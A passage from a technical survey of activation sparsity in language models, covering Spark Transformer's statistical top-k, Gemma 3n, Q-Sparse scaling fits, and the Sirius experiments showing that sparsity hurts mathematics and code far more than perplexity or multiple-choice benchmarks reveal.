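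The size of the slowdown depends on the setup. *A Faster Generalized Two-Stage Approximate Top-K* (2025) timed one MLP layer in a variant of Gemma 2 9B, with 24,576 neurons, of which top-k kept 512. A forward and backward pass took 33 milliseconds without top-k and 89 milliseconds with the older TPU method at a recall target of 95%, or 2.7 times as long. Spark Transformer also uses top-k in its attention layers, which may explain part of the gap between the 2.7-fold and 10-fold slowdowns. Even a 2.7-fold slowdown in the MLP layer would roughly double the time for a whole transformer block, since the attention layer takes only another 16 milliseconds. The paper's improved approximate method took 38 milliseconds, so there is now more than one way to avoid most of the slowdown.

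### Statistical top-k

You and colleagues avoid sorting altogether. Their statistical top-k assumes that a layer's pre-activations roughly follow a normal distribution and works out where the cutoff should be. If z is the list of m pre-activations for one token, then

cutoff θ = mean(z) + std(z) · Q(1 − k/m)

output = max(0, z − θ)

Here std is the standard deviation, and Q is the quantile function of the standard normal distribution, so a share p of that distribution lies below Q(p). To keep 8% of the neurons, the cutoff must have 92% of the distribution below it, and Q(0.92) is about 1.405. If a token's pre-activations have a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 2, the cutoff is −0.5 + 2 × 1.405 = 2.31. A pre-activation of 3.0 then becomes 3.0 − 2.31 = 0.69, and one of 2.0 becomes zero because it is below the cutoff.

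Computing the mean and standard deviation takes about two operations per neuron, similar to a normalisation layer, and training slowed very little. The second line of the formula is soft thresholding. You and colleagues chose it because the jump in hard thresholding can make gradient descent harder, and they report that it gave better quality. Smoothing the remaining corner at the cutoff brought no further improvement.

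One can also view the method as the shifted ReLU that Mirzadeh and colleagues proposed, with a shift that the model recalculates for each token. This removes the main weakness of a fixed cutoff. If all the pre-activations are half as large for the next token, the cutoff halves too, and the same neurons stay active.

### When the count goes wrong

The assumption that pre-activations are normally distributed holds at the start of training because the weights are random draws from a normal distribution, but nothing guarantees it later. Spark Transformer reports that pre-activations in the finished model were still close to normal in four layers, checked at two positions in an essay. The share of active neurons also stayed near 8% through the end of training at 480,000 steps.

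The Spark Transformer paper proves that the number of active neurons gets closer to k as layers get wider, provided the pre-activations are independent draws from one normal distribution. The guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. For a layer with 13,824 neurons and a target of 8%, it guarantees only that the active share is within 24 percentage points of the target with 95% probability. Ordinary sampling variation would be only about 0.2 points, so the measurements are much better evidence than the theorem.

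The method would keep far too few neurons if a small number had extreme values. Suppose 1 neuron in 1,000 has a pre-activation of 50, while the others follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The extreme values raise the overall standard deviation to 1.87 and the cutoff to about 2.68. Only about 0.5% of the neurons then exceed the cutoff, instead of 8%. A skewed or two-peaked distribution would also change the number kept.

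Keeping the wrong number of neurons does less harm here than a wrong guess by one of Deja Vu's predictors, because the model used the same selection rule throughout training. It would mainly make the work per token less predictable, although leaving a layer with very few neurons could also reduce output quality.

In larger models, one layer's neurons are often spread over several chips. To get the cutoff for the whole layer, each chip would only need to send the others its own mean and variance. The Spark Transformer paper describes this solution, but its 2-billion-parameter model did not need it.

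### Part of the input as the predictor

In an ordinary gated MLP, the gate and the up projection both read the whole token vector x. Spark Transformer splits x into x₁, its first r numbers, and x₂, the rest:

y = D( GELU(Tₖ(G x₁)) ⊙ U x₂ )

Tₖ is statistical top-k. GELU turns zero into zero, so a neuron that Tₖ drops adds nothing to the output. For each token, the computer goes through these steps:

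1. Compute G x₁ for all neurons.
2. Calculate the cutoff, subtract it and set negative results to zero.
3. Load the rows of U for the surviving neurons and multiply them by x₂.
4. Load the matching columns of D and add up the contributions.

Only the first step involves every neuron, and it uses less than half of the token's vector. In Spark Transformer, the gate uses r = 1,024 of the vector's 2,304 numbers. The gate and up matrices are smaller than usual because each takes only part of the input. Spark Transformer uses the saved parameters to widen the hidden layer to 13,824 neurons, compared with 9,216 in Gemma-2. It sets k to 1,106. The table gives the operations for one token in one MLP layer, in millions.

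| Part | Calculation with skipping | Without skipping | With skipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 2 × 1,024 × 13,824 | 28.3 | 28.3 |
| Up | 2 × 1,280 × 1,106 | 35.4 | 2.8 |
| Down | 2 × 2,304 × 1,106 | 63.7 | 5.1 |
| Total | | 127.4 | 36.2 |

Gemma-2's MLP layer also needs 127.4 million operations, so Spark Transformer reduces the arithmetic by a factor of 3.5. The Spark Transformer paper also gives a factor of 3.2, which assumes that the gate reads exactly half of the vector. Both figures exceed the limit of 3 for an ordinary gated MLP that computes its gate in full.

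The gate accounts for 78% of the remaining work, so making the layer sparser would help little. Even with almost no active neurons, the total reduction would be only 4.5-fold. Reducing r, the number of inputs the gate uses, would save more, but r = 1,024 gave the lowest loss in test runs covering about 5% of normal training. In these runs, quality varied little when 5% to 10% of the neurons were kept, but was worse at 3%.

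Deja Vu's predictors were separate networks that imitated a finished model and sometimes missed active neurons. Spark Transformer's predictor cannot miss them, because the gate's choice of neurons is part of what the layer computes. It also needs no separate training stage. However, it is hard to add to an existing model. Chong You and colleagues say that the layer differs too much from a standard gated MLP for fine-tuning to convert one into the other, so a developer has to commit to the design before pretraining. They argue that the savings at inference would justify this for a model that serves many users.

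### What happened to quality

On the benchmarks that Google used for Gemma-2, Spark Transformer's quality was 0.9% lower on average. That is a small loss for a model that uses 8% of its MLP neurons, and it comes from a full pretraining run with a proper dense baseline, which the ReLU conversions lacked. But it is only one result from one fairly small model, and individual skills may have changed by more than the average, as they did in ProSparse.

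The average does not isolate the effect of the sparse MLP either, because the model also has sparse attention. In each attention head, a token normally attends to thousands of earlier tokens. Spark Transformer scores those tokens using half of the numbers in each query and key, then attends to at most 256 of them. You et al. trained a version of Gemma-2 with sparse attention only and compared its loss with those of Gemma-2 and Spark Transformer over the first 80,000 steps. Sparse attention alone slightly lowered the loss. Adding the sparse MLP raised it, leaving the full Spark Transformer slightly worse than Gemma-2. With only the sparse MLP, the average would therefore probably have fallen by a little more than 0.9%.

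You and colleagues also compared the sparse MLP with simpler alternatives. They trained versions of Gemma-2 2B for one-sixth of the normal length with one change each:

| Change to the MLP layer | Result compared with the Spark MLP |
|---|---|
| ReLU in place of GELU | larger loss in quality |
| Squared ReLU in place of GELU | too little reduction in arithmetic |
| Plain top-k before GELU, 8% active | larger loss in quality |

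The Spark Transformer team expected the split input to save arithmetic, but were surprised that it also improved quality. When they added statistical top-k to Gemma-2's MLP and attention layers without the split, the loss was clearly higher than Gemma-2's, and the gap kept growing over the first 80,000 training steps. They offer no detailed explanation, but layer width is a likely factor. If the plain version kept Gemma-2's 9,216 neurons, 8% is only 737 active neurons, while the Spark MLP has 1,106 for the same number of parameters.

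*Accelerating Transformer Inference and Training with 2:4 Activation Sparsity* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens in which replacing SwiGLU with squared ReLU made 84% to 98% of the activations zero without reducing accuracy. The earlier result for squared ReLU therefore does not mean that the function harms models. Chong You and colleagues object that it saved little arithmetic. Squared ReLU gives no direct control over the number of active neurons, and it has no built-in predictor, so the first part of the layer stays dense.

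### Speed on CPUs and a small GPU

You and colleagues modified two popular inference programs, one for CPUs and one for GPUs, so that they load only the weights of active neurons. With one request at a time, they measured these decoding speedups:

| Hardware | Compared with | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 4-core CPU, 4,096-token prompt | Gemma-2 | 1.64× |
| 16-core CPU, various prompt lengths | Spark Transformer without skipping | 1.35× to 1.79× |
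| Nvidia T4 GPU, various prompt lengths | Spark Transformer without skipping | 1.25× to 1.40× |

On the 4-core CPU, the time per token fell from 141 to 86 milliseconds. The T4 is a low-end card, and the paper has no measurements on the faster GPUs that serve most commercial models. Chen's measurements on the L4 and H100 suggest that the speedup could be smaller on those GPUs, because loading weights takes a smaller share of the time.

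Sparse attention contributes to all of these figures. With a prompt of 256 tokens, where attention has nothing to drop, the sparse MLP provided most of the speedup. With a prompt of 4,096 tokens, sparse attention provided most of it. The arithmetic alone would suggest otherwise. Using the paper's formulas, one block needs the following millions of operations per token:

| Length of context | Dense | Sparse MLP only | Sparse attention only | Both |
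|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 tokens | 172 | 81 | 172 | 81 |
| 8,192 tokens | 245 | 154 | 191 | 99 |

Even at 8,192 tokens, well over half of the saved operations are in the MLP. Attention must therefore take more time per operation than the MLP on these processors, so operation counts poorly predict which change makes the model faster.

The table suggests a speedup of 2.1 times for short prompts, but it leaves out the final layer, which computes a score for each token in the vocabulary. Gemma-2's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so this layer is large for such a small model. Including it lowers the expected speedup to about 1.7 times, which is closer to the speedup measured on CPUs.

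The advantage also changes when the processor handles several tokens together. You et al. tested this during prefill on the 16-core CPU by varying how many tokens of a 4,096-token prompt it processed at once. Going from one token to two made Gemma-2 faster because both tokens could use the same loaded weights. The same change hardly helped Spark Transformer, since two tokens rarely activate the same neurons. Gemma-2 improved little beyond 8 tokens, when arithmetic became the limit. Spark Transformer kept improving up to about 64 tokens because it needs less arithmetic per token.

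Spark Transformer's speed advantage over Gemma-2 was therefore largest for single tokens and for large groups. At a group size of 64, it processed prompt tokens 1.86 times as fast as Gemma-2 on the 4-core CPU. At that size, sparsity saves arithmetic but very little weight loading. If 64 tokens each picked a random 8% of the neurons, together they would need almost every neuron in the layer, but a CPU can still skip the arithmetic for each token's unused neurons. The Spark Transformer paper reports no such test on a GPU.

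### Gemma 3n

Google used statistical top-k in Gemma 3n, a family of models released in 2025 for phones and other small devices. The models can process text, images and sound. The documentation for Gemma, Google's code library for these models, lists a sparsity of 0.95 for the first 10 layers of E4B, the larger version, and 0 for the other 25. It shows the same pattern for E2B, the smaller version, with 10 sparse layers followed by 20 dense ones.

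Hugging Face's *Gemma3n* documentation gives the same values for E4B and describes them as the factor for extracting the top-k activations. A newer copy of that page, *Gemma3n*, calls the feature statistical top-k and links to the Spark Transformer paper. pccx's *Gemma 3N*, a set of notes by hardware developers, writes out the rule:

cutoff = mean + 1.645 × standard deviation

The number 1.645 is Q(0.95). The model subtracts the cutoff from the gate's output, sets negative results to zero, applies GELU and multiplies the result by the up projection. About 819 of the 16,384 neurons in each of E4B's sparse layers should remain active.

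Gemma 3n uses this rule in an ordinary gated MLP, without Spark Transformer's split input. A program that skips the inactive neurons therefore still has to compute the whole gate, so at 95% sparsity a sparse layer needs only 2.7 times less arithmetic than a dense one. Since most layers are dense, the total arithmetic in the MLP layers falls by only 18% in E4B and 21% in E2B. Google was willing to release a model with this kind of sparsity, but the sparsity can save much less arithmetic than the 95% figure suggests.

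*Introducing Gemma 3n* (Sanseviero and Ballantyne, 2025), Google's developer guide for the launch, explains several other efficiency features. These include nesting the smaller E2B model inside E4B and keeping some parameters out of the GPU's memory. The guide doesn't mention activation sparsity, so it gives no reason for limiting it to the first 10 layers.

Older results suggest that early layers may tolerate sparsity better. In OPT, Voita et al. found dead neurons only in the first half of the network, and Deja Vu's predictors were most accurate in the early layers. Google may also have found that making later layers sparse reduced quality too much. You et al. mention HiRE, an earlier method from an overlapping group of researchers, which kept quality almost unchanged with strong top-k sparsity, but only in selected layers. If Google limited sparsity in Gemma 3n to preserve quality, Spark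 Transformer's 92% sparsity in every layer may be harder to reproduce than its benchmark average suggests. This is a guess, and Gemma 3n's benchmark scores can't settle it without a dense version trained on the same data.

### Sparse inputs to every matrix: Q-Sparse

Spark Transformer leaves some matrices dense, including those that produce attention's queries, keys and values. *Q-Sparse* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) applies top-k to the input of every matrix in the attention and MLP layers. For each matrix, it keeps the k inputs with the largest absolute values, sets the others to zero and rescales the result. As in TEAL, this mostly drops coordinates of the token's vector and drops neurons only at the down matrix, but Q-Sparse, unlike TEAL, trains the model to work this way. The MLP layers use squared ReLU in the gate, which adds more zeros.

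Training with top-k has a problem that statistical selection of the cutoff does not address. The backward pass calculates a gradient for each number, which tells the optimiser whether the number should grow or shrink. If top-k has set a number to zero, its ordinary gradient is zero as well. Training then gets no direct signal that the number would have been useful. Q-Sparse uses a straight-through estimator, which passes the gradient back as if top-k had dropped nothing. Write gⱼ for the gradient that arrives from the matrix at position j:

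| | Number kept by top-k | Number dropped by top-k |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | gⱼ | 0 |
| Straight-through gradient | gⱼ | gⱼ |

For the activations 3.0, −0.2, 0.6, 1.4, −1.1 and 0.1, top-k with k = 2 keeps 3.0 and 1.4. Suppose the loss would fall if the third activation, 0.6, were larger and contributed to the output. The ordinary gradient for 0.6 is zero because top-k drops it, but training with the straight-through gradient raises it, and after enough steps it may enter the top two.

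The difference builds up over many layers because each use of top-k removes part of the gradient during backpropagation. In a 300-million-parameter model with half of the inputs dropped, ordinary gradients became very small in the lowest layers, while straight-through gradients kept roughly their normal size. Removing the straight-through estimator or replacing top-k with ReLU clearly worsened the training loss. The ReLU model also gradually lost its sparsity during training, mostly at the inputs to the query, key, value, gate and up matrices.

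### How the penalty grows

Wang and colleagues trained models with 300 million to 7 billion parameters and fitted a formula for the loss. N is the number of parameters, and S is the share that the model skips for each token:

L(N, S) = E + A(S) / N^α

A(S) = B + C · exp(β / (1 − S))

E is the loss that no increase in size can remove. The fitted constants are E = 1.86, B = 0.01, C = 1.89, α = 0.10 and β = 0.05. A(S) sets the size of the rest of the loss, so its growth shows the penalty for sparsity at a fixed model size:

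| Sparsity | Increase in the reducible part of the loss |
|---|---|
| 40% | 3% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 60% | 8% |
| 80% | 22% |
| 90% | 57% |

The penalty is small up to about 50% sparsity and then rises quickly. Sparsity here is measured across all the matrices together, so these percentages don't apply directly to Spark Transformer, whose 92% covers only the MLP neurons.

Wang and colleagues say that a model with about 40% sparsity matches a dense model of the same size. The reducible part of its training loss is 3% higher, which is hard to see on a plot. But loss falls so slowly with size that, by the same formula, the sparse model is only as good as a dense model about 30% smaller. It uses 40% fewer parameters for each token, so it still uses fewer than that smaller dense model, but the saving is less than Wang and colleagues' claim implies.

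They also ask which sparsity is best when the number of active parameters, Nₐ = N(1 − S), is fixed. More sparsity then allows a larger model but makes each parameter less useful. If we ignore the tiny constant B, the loss is lowest when

1 − S = β / α

The rounded constants give 50% sparsity, and Wang and colleagues report 45.58% from the unrounded ones. For BitNet models, whose weights can only be −1, 0 or 1, the best sparsity is 61.25%.

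At 45.58% sparsity, a model has 1.84 times as many parameters as it uses for each token. By my calculation from the formula, it performs about as well as a dense model with 1.2 times as many parameters as the sparse model uses per token.

 The developer has to train and store the remaining parameters all the same, so this is a modest gain.

The gap between sparse and dense models shrinks as models get larger, and Wang and colleagues conclude that a large enough sparse model can eventually match a dense one. But with α = 0.10, a model ten times larger shrinks the gap by only 21%, and halving it takes about a thousand times as many parameters.

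### Q-Sparse on finished models

Wang and colleagues also trained Mistral 7B for another 40 billion tokens with different kinds of sparsity. Their dense baseline had the same further training, which makes this a fairer test than most of the ReLU conversions had. The scores are averages over five benchmarks:

| Version of Mistral 7B | Active parameters | Inactive neurons | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
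| Dense | 7.0 billion | 0% | 64.6 |
| Q-Sparse, milder | 3.8 billion | 60% | 63.7 |
| Q-Sparse, stronger | 2.9 billion | 80% | 61.7 |
| dReLU | 5.4 billion | 86% | 61.0 |
| Two-stage relufication | 5.0 billion | 79% | 60.8 |

TurboSparse's converted Mistral scored higher than the original, but the dReLU row strengthens the suspicion that those gains came from new data. The dReLU model in that row scored 3.6 points lower than a dense model trained on the same extra data. TurboSparse's model had almost four times as much further training as that dReLU model, which may have repaired some of the damage.

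Q-Sparse did better at a similar share of inactive neurons while also skipping about half of the inputs to the other matrices. The drop in score was smaller still in a separate test of fine-tuning on instruction data, where Mistral scored 66.4 with 4.3 billion active parameters and the dense version scored 66.8. None of these experiments measured speed, so the savings are known only in terms of active parameters.

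Wang and colleagues propose Block Q-Sparse for batches. It divides the inputs into blocks of 32 and applies top-k within each block, a regular pattern that suits GPU kernels better than zeros in arbitrary places. The fine-tuned Mistral with 4.3 billion active parameters scored 65.9 with Block Q-Sparse, half a point less than with ordinary Q-Sparse.

The scaling experiments used only 50 billion training tokens per model, a small fraction of what developers use today. If the penalty grew with more data, the formula would underestimate it for real models. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Language Models with Fully Sparse Activations*, also varied the amount of data and found that it hardly affected the gap to dense models. They again used squared ReLU, with top-k and the straight-through estimator for the remaining inputs. As before, the gap narrowed with model size and grew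 more than proportionally with sparsity.

They also found a smaller penalty for larger models when they made already trained dense models sparse, with or without fine-tuning, as did Szatkowski and colleagues. Yin and Li found the opposite at 85% sparsity, perhaps partly because the penalty rises steeply at high sparsity.

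## Reasoning losses that perplexity hides: the Sirius experiments

A sparse model can keep almost the same perplexity and multiple-choice scores as the original and still be much worse at solving problems. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts existing text. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to the n tokens that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp( −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n )

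A perplexity of 6 means that, on average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens. Because perplexity is based on an average over all tokens, rare errors barely change it. Suppose sparsity has no effect on 99 of every 100 tokens, but lowers the probability of the right token from 0.9 to 0.1 on the other one. The average of −ln p rises by 0.01 × ln 9 = 0.022, which raises a perplexity of 6.00 to 6.13. This 2% increase is about what CATS caused at 50% sparsity.

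Rare errors matter much more in a long answer. If each token independently has a 1% chance of being an error that ruins the answer, a 200-token solution has a 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13% chance of avoiding one. If the chance per token is 0.1%, that rises to 82%. These are rough estimates, because real errors aren't independent and a model sometimes corrects its own.

Perplexity tests also give the model the correct text up to each token, whereas a model writing an answer has to continue from its own text, including any mistakes. Most multiple-choice tests only compare the probabilities the model assigns to the listed answers, so the model doesn't write anything.

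### Tasks that survive sparsity and tasks that don't

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sirius*, tested sparse models on tasks that require a written answer. They made the MLP layers 50% sparse in two ways:

- **Per token:** as in CATS, the model computes the gate in full for each token and keeps the neurons with the largest gate outputs. (They used top-k instead of a cutoff.) Llama-3-8B then uses 76% of its weights for each token.
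- **Per prompt:** as in an earlier method called Griffin, the model picks the neurons that were most active while it read the prompt and uses only those for the whole answer. It can skip gate weights too, so it uses 65% of its weights.

These are the scores for Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| Task | Dense | Per token | Per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising news articles (CNN/DailyMail) | 12.4 | 11.7 | 11.4 |
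| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | 61.5 | 58.3 | 60.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 75.5 | 58.7 | 38.6 |
| Writing Python functions (HumanEval) | 56.0 | 45.7 | 20.7 |
| General knowledge, with written reasoning (MMLU) | 62.3 | 53.0 | 55.6 |

(The main results in *Sirius* show CoQA rising to 66 with sparsity, but those numbers match the appendix's results for a different model, the base version of Llama-3-8B. The table uses the appendix's figures for the right model.)

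Sparsity did little harm when the answer was in the prompt. The summarisation score, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, fell slightly here and not at all in a second run on part of the data. Scores on mathematics and code fell sharply, especially with per-prompt selection. The loss on MMLU suggests that sparsity also makes it harder for the model to recall facts, which would fit the view of Geva and colleagues that MLP layers act as memories.

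Zhou and colleagues also report that per-token sparsity often improved scores on TruthfulQA. One of the scores rose from 49.5 to 52.0 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct but fell from 51.2 to 48.4 for the 70B model, so the improvement is not reliable.

### The half-sparse 70B model

*Sirius* reports that a half-sparse Llama-3-70B did worse on GSM8K than the dense 8B model, even though the sparse model still used more than 40 billion parameters per token. Zhou and colleagues conclude that this makes contextual sparsity "utterly not useful" for complex reasoning.

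When neurons were selected once per prompt, the sparse 70B model scored 74.1 against 76.1 for the dense 8B model in one set of runs, and 76.5 against 74.6 in another. These results are best read as a tie, which is still very poor for a model several times as expensive to run. With per-token selection, the 70B model scored 87.3, close to its dense score of 90.1. Most of the loss here therefore comes from keeping the same neurons for the whole prompt, rather than from sparsity itself.

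They also argue that better-trained models lose more. Llama 3 models are much better at mathematics than Llama 2 models of similar size, so they compared the two generations on GSM8K:

| Model | Dense | Per token | Per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 18.6 | 16.3 | 15.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 74.6 | 64.8 | 36.4 |
| Llama-2-70B | 45.1 | 38.6 | 39.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | 92.1 | 88.6 | 76.5 |

The claim holds with per-prompt selection, where Llama-3-8B lost about half of its score and Llama-2-7B lost 18%. But with per-token selection, the two small models lost nearly the same share, 13% and 12%, and Llama-3-70B lost only 4% while Llama-2-70B lost 14%. Measuring losses in points exaggerates the difference between the small models, because a model that solves 19% of the problems can lose at most 19 points.

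### One wrong token in a sound argument

Zhou and colleagues read many cases where the sparse and dense models disagreed. The sparse model usually took the same approach as the dense model and often wrote the same number of sentences before its first mistake. Then it miscalculated, took a wrong step or, more rarely, wrote something nonsensical. It then continued coherently, as if the mistake were correct.

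To test whether a few tokens were responsible for the lost accuracy, Sirius ran the dense model alongside the per-prompt sparse model and had the dense model replace tokens it considered unlikely. Replacing 6% of the tokens recovered most of Llama-3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K, and replacing 11% recovered all of it. For Llama-2-7B, about 10% was enough.

Most of those replacements were probably unnecessary. Per-prompt sparsity cut the number of correct answers roughly in half. If a typical solution has 150 tokens and errors are independent, one token with a fatal error in about 220 is enough to do that. These tokens are hard to find using the sparse model's uncertainty, because the model was often confident when it made a mistake. When Zhou and colleagues used that uncertainty to decide when to run the dense model, it ran about once every four tokens, which would cancel most of the savings from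 sparsity.

### Periodic checks by the dense model

Sirius therefore checks at fixed intervals. The dense model's weights have to be in memory anyway, since any of them may be needed for the next token or prompt. With an interval of 16 tokens, it works like this:

1. The sparse model writes a chunk of tokens.
2. The dense model reads the whole chunk in one parallel pass. On an A100, reading 64 tokens takes only about 1 millisecond longer than reading one, because loading the weights takes most of the time.
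3. The dense model replaces the chunk's entries in the cache, where the attention layers store information about earlier tokens. The sparse model then continues from more accurate information.
4. If the dense model gives a token a probability below 0.1, it deletes that token and everything after it, and writes a token of its own. The sparse model resumes from there.

This resembles speculative decoding, but Sirius accepts any reasonably likely token, so its output can differ from the dense model's. Speculative decoding must match the dense model's output exactly, so it would reject more of the sparse model's tokens. Zhou and colleagues calculate that, even with the best chunk length, speculative decoding would use 86% as many weights per token as the dense model.

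The cost of Sirius in weights per token, as a share of the dense model's, is

cost = ((n − 1) · d + 1) / a

where n is the interval, d is the share of weights that the sparse model uses, and a is the average number of tokens that survive each check. For Llama-3-8B with d = 0.65, n = 16 and a = 13.69, the cost is 0.78. To raise a, Sirius can also have the sparse model write several alternative continuations, from which the dense model picks the one that survives longest. This brings the cost down to 0.71.

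The improvement was large. On GSM8K, the per-prompt model rose from 38.4 to 70.5 and the per-token model from 58.7 to 72.8, compared with 75.4 for the dense model. The corrected per-prompt model beat the uncorrected per-token one while using fewer weights (71% against 76%). On HumanEval, the per-prompt model rose from 20.7 to 52.4. The corrected per-token model scored 61.6, above the dense model's 56.1, but HumanEval has only 164 problems and Zhou and colleagues picked the best setting for each result. Correction helped less with knowledge. The per-token model's MMLU score rose only from 53.0 to 57.1, compared with 62.3 for the dense model.

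Rollback, the deletion in step 4, produces most of the improvement. In a test on a fifth of GSM8K, the per-prompt model scored 36.7. Replacing only the latest token at each check raised this to 38.3, and rewriting the cache as well raised it to 48.9. Rollback and replacement without cache rewriting scored 65.9, and all three together scored 66.7. Rewriting the cache is still worthwhile because more tokens are kept at each check.

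These are the times per token for a single request, with per-prompt sparsity:

| Model and hardware | Dense | Sparse | Sirius | Speedup with Sirius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, A40 | 30.9 ms | 20.7 ms | 24.1 ms | 1.28× |
| Llama-3-8B, A100 | 13.3 ms | 9.6 ms | 11.1 ms | 1.20× |
| Llama-3-8B, H100 | 8.6 ms | 6.6 ms | 7.7 ms | 1.12× |
| Llama-3-70B, L40 with weights in CPU memory | 5.72 s | 3.57 s | 3.68 s | 1.55× |

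In these runs, the 8B model with Sirius scored about 71 on GSM8K, 5 points below the dense model. Few people would accept that loss for a 12% speedup on an H100. The 70B model with Sirius scored 87.2, 3 points below the dense model, and took over a third less time. Sirius is therefore most useful when the model doesn't fit on the GPU and loading weights is very slow.

### The same gap in newer methods

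Many of the results for other methods could not have revealed losses like these. The CATS results come mostly from multiple-choice tasks, and Yin and Li used only common-sense tasks. Of the nine tasks that Szatkowski and colleagues used to measure critical sparsity, seven offer a choice of answers and two require a word or short phrase. Agarwalla and Lin include GSM8K, but only in an average of eight tasks, so a 16-point drop on it would lower the average by just 2 points. Agarwalla and Lin also found that on Llama-3-8B at 70% sparsity, TEAL had lower perplexity than WINA (24.1 against 27.8) but also lower average accuracy (52.6 against 55.3).

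The RoShift paper gives separate scores for seven multiple-choice tasks and four tasks that require a written answer: GSM8K, harder mathematics (MATH-500), Python problems (MBPP) and a set of reasoning puzzles (BBH). Averaging the two groups separately gives these losses at 50% sparsity, in points:

| Model | TEAL, multiple choice | TEAL, written | RoShift, multiple choice | RoShift, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
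| Llama-2-7B | 3.3 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.8 | 6.2 | 1.4 | 4.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.2 | 3.6 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5 | 5.1 | 0.3 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0.8 | 2.7 |

Four of the five models lost more on written answers than on multiple-choice questions, and Qwen2.5-7B with RoShift lost 13 times as much. The setup favoured the written tasks, because Song and colleagues kept the model dense while it processed those prompts but made it sparse throughout the multiple-choice questions. Llama-2-7B is the exception, probably because it could solve few of the written problems to begin with, scoring only 14.6 on GSM8K and 3.2 on MATH-500.

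Still, these losses are far smaller than those in *Sirius*. RoShift skips half of the arithmetic in the transformer blocks and lowers Llama-3.1-8B's GSM8K score by about 4 points, from 48.9 to 44.6. Per-token selection in *Sirius* skips about a quarter of the weights and lowers the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B's score by 17 points. The models differ, but better selection avoids much of the loss.

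### Models that reason at length

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, so errors have more chances to build up. Kim, Takashiro and colleagues (2026), in *Batch-wise Adaptive Pruning*, tested two of them at 50% sparsity on five sets of mathematics and science problems. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the scores were:

| Task | Dense | TEAL, one request | Griffin |
|---|---|---|---|
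| GSM8K (100 problems) | 92.0 | 91.0 | 22.0 |
| MATH500 | 91.8 | 86.8 | 14.8 |
| Minerva Math | 39.7 | 40.1 | 11.0 |
| AMC23 competition (40 problems) | 87.5 | 80.0 | 10.0 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 52.5 | 43.4 | 15.2 |
| Average | 72.7 | 68.3 | 14.6 |

On six ordinary multiple-choice and common-sense tasks, TEAL lowered this model's average by only 0.8 points. On MATH500, AMC23 and GPQA Diamond, the model lost 5 to 9 points, and the average for its Llama-based version fell from 71.3 to 63.5. Griffin failed completely, because neurons chosen from the prompt don't suit the reasoning that follows. Kim and colleagues found that over 70% of the important neurons became active more than once while the model wrote its answer, typically about 20 tokens apart.

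TEAL failed just as badly when the GPU processed four requests together and they had to share one selection of inputs, with the average score falling to 14.3. Kim and colleagues attribute this mainly to TEAL's fixed cutoffs, which no longer give the intended sparsity after averaging over several requests. On MATH500, the model still scored 90.8 at a target of 40% sparsity but only 11.2 at 50%, where 97% of its answers ended in endless repetition. In one answer, the model found the right probability, 11/36, then kept generating doubts about it until it reached its output limit.

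Their own method uses top-k to choose neurons for the whole batch, updates the choice about every 20 tokens and keeps a record of which neurons were important earlier. It scored 54.0 with four requests, far better than TEAL but 19 points below the dense model. Its average on the ordinary tasks, however, was within a point of the dense model's.

TEAL's results with a single request are better than the simple survival calculation would suggest. If every small error made the final answer wrong, answers this long would almost never be right. Reasoning models often go back and check their work, so they may recover from some of the errors that sparsity causes. Szatkowski and colleagues similarly found that the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B tolerated sparsity slightly better on GSM8K than the ordinary version did.

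The recovery may take extra time, though. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, sparsity made the reasoning model write longer answers, and its score fell sharply because many of them exceeded the length limit. If sparsity makes each token 1.4 times faster to generate but the answer 1.4 times longer, the user waits just as long, and tests that report only tokens per second would not show this.

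Models don't always tolerate less sparsity when they generate long answers. Szatkowski and colleagues tested LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, which produces all parts of a text in parallel and refines them over many steps. It tolerated about 80% sparsity on the code-generation benchmark HumanEval, more than on most of the multiple-choice tasks, possibly because later steps correct some of the errors from earlier ones.

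None of these tests uses very long prompts, such as whole books or large codebases. The good results on summarisation and CoQA come from news articles and short passages, so they are weak evidence of how well a sparse model can find one detail among 100,000 tokens.

### Models trained to be sparse

The evidence is weaker for models trained with sparsity. TurboSparse and ProSparse improved in mathematics or code, but their new training data may explain the gains. Spark Transformer lost only 0.9% on average, but its loss in reasoning could be larger.

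Results from mixture-of-experts models give some reason for concern that sparsity can harm reasoning without raising pretraining loss. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes models trained on 125 billion tokens, mostly Python code, with equal computation per token but different levels of sparsity. Beyond a certain point, sparser models solved fewer problems on HumanEval and MBPP even though their pretraining loss kept improving. The same happened in mathematics. Sparser models did better only when computation per token was low.

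Wang and colleagues used pretraining loss to find the best sparsity for Q-Sparse, about 46%. Sparsity among neurons is not the same as sparsity among experts, but if neurons behave like experts in this respect, the best sparsity for reasoning would be lower.

### Do larger models lose less?

Szatkowski and colleagues found that larger models generally tolerate more sparsity, which seems to conflict with the failure of the 70B model in *Sirius*. Much of the conflict comes from a difference in method. They choose activations anew for every token, while the 70B model failed only when it had to keep the same neurons for a whole answer. With per-token selection, Llama-3-70B lost 3 points on GSM8K and Llama-3-8B lost 10, so the larger model also tolerated sparsity better in mathematics.

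The claim that better-trained models lose more applies to models of similar size with different training, so it can be true even if larger models lose less than smaller ones with the same training.

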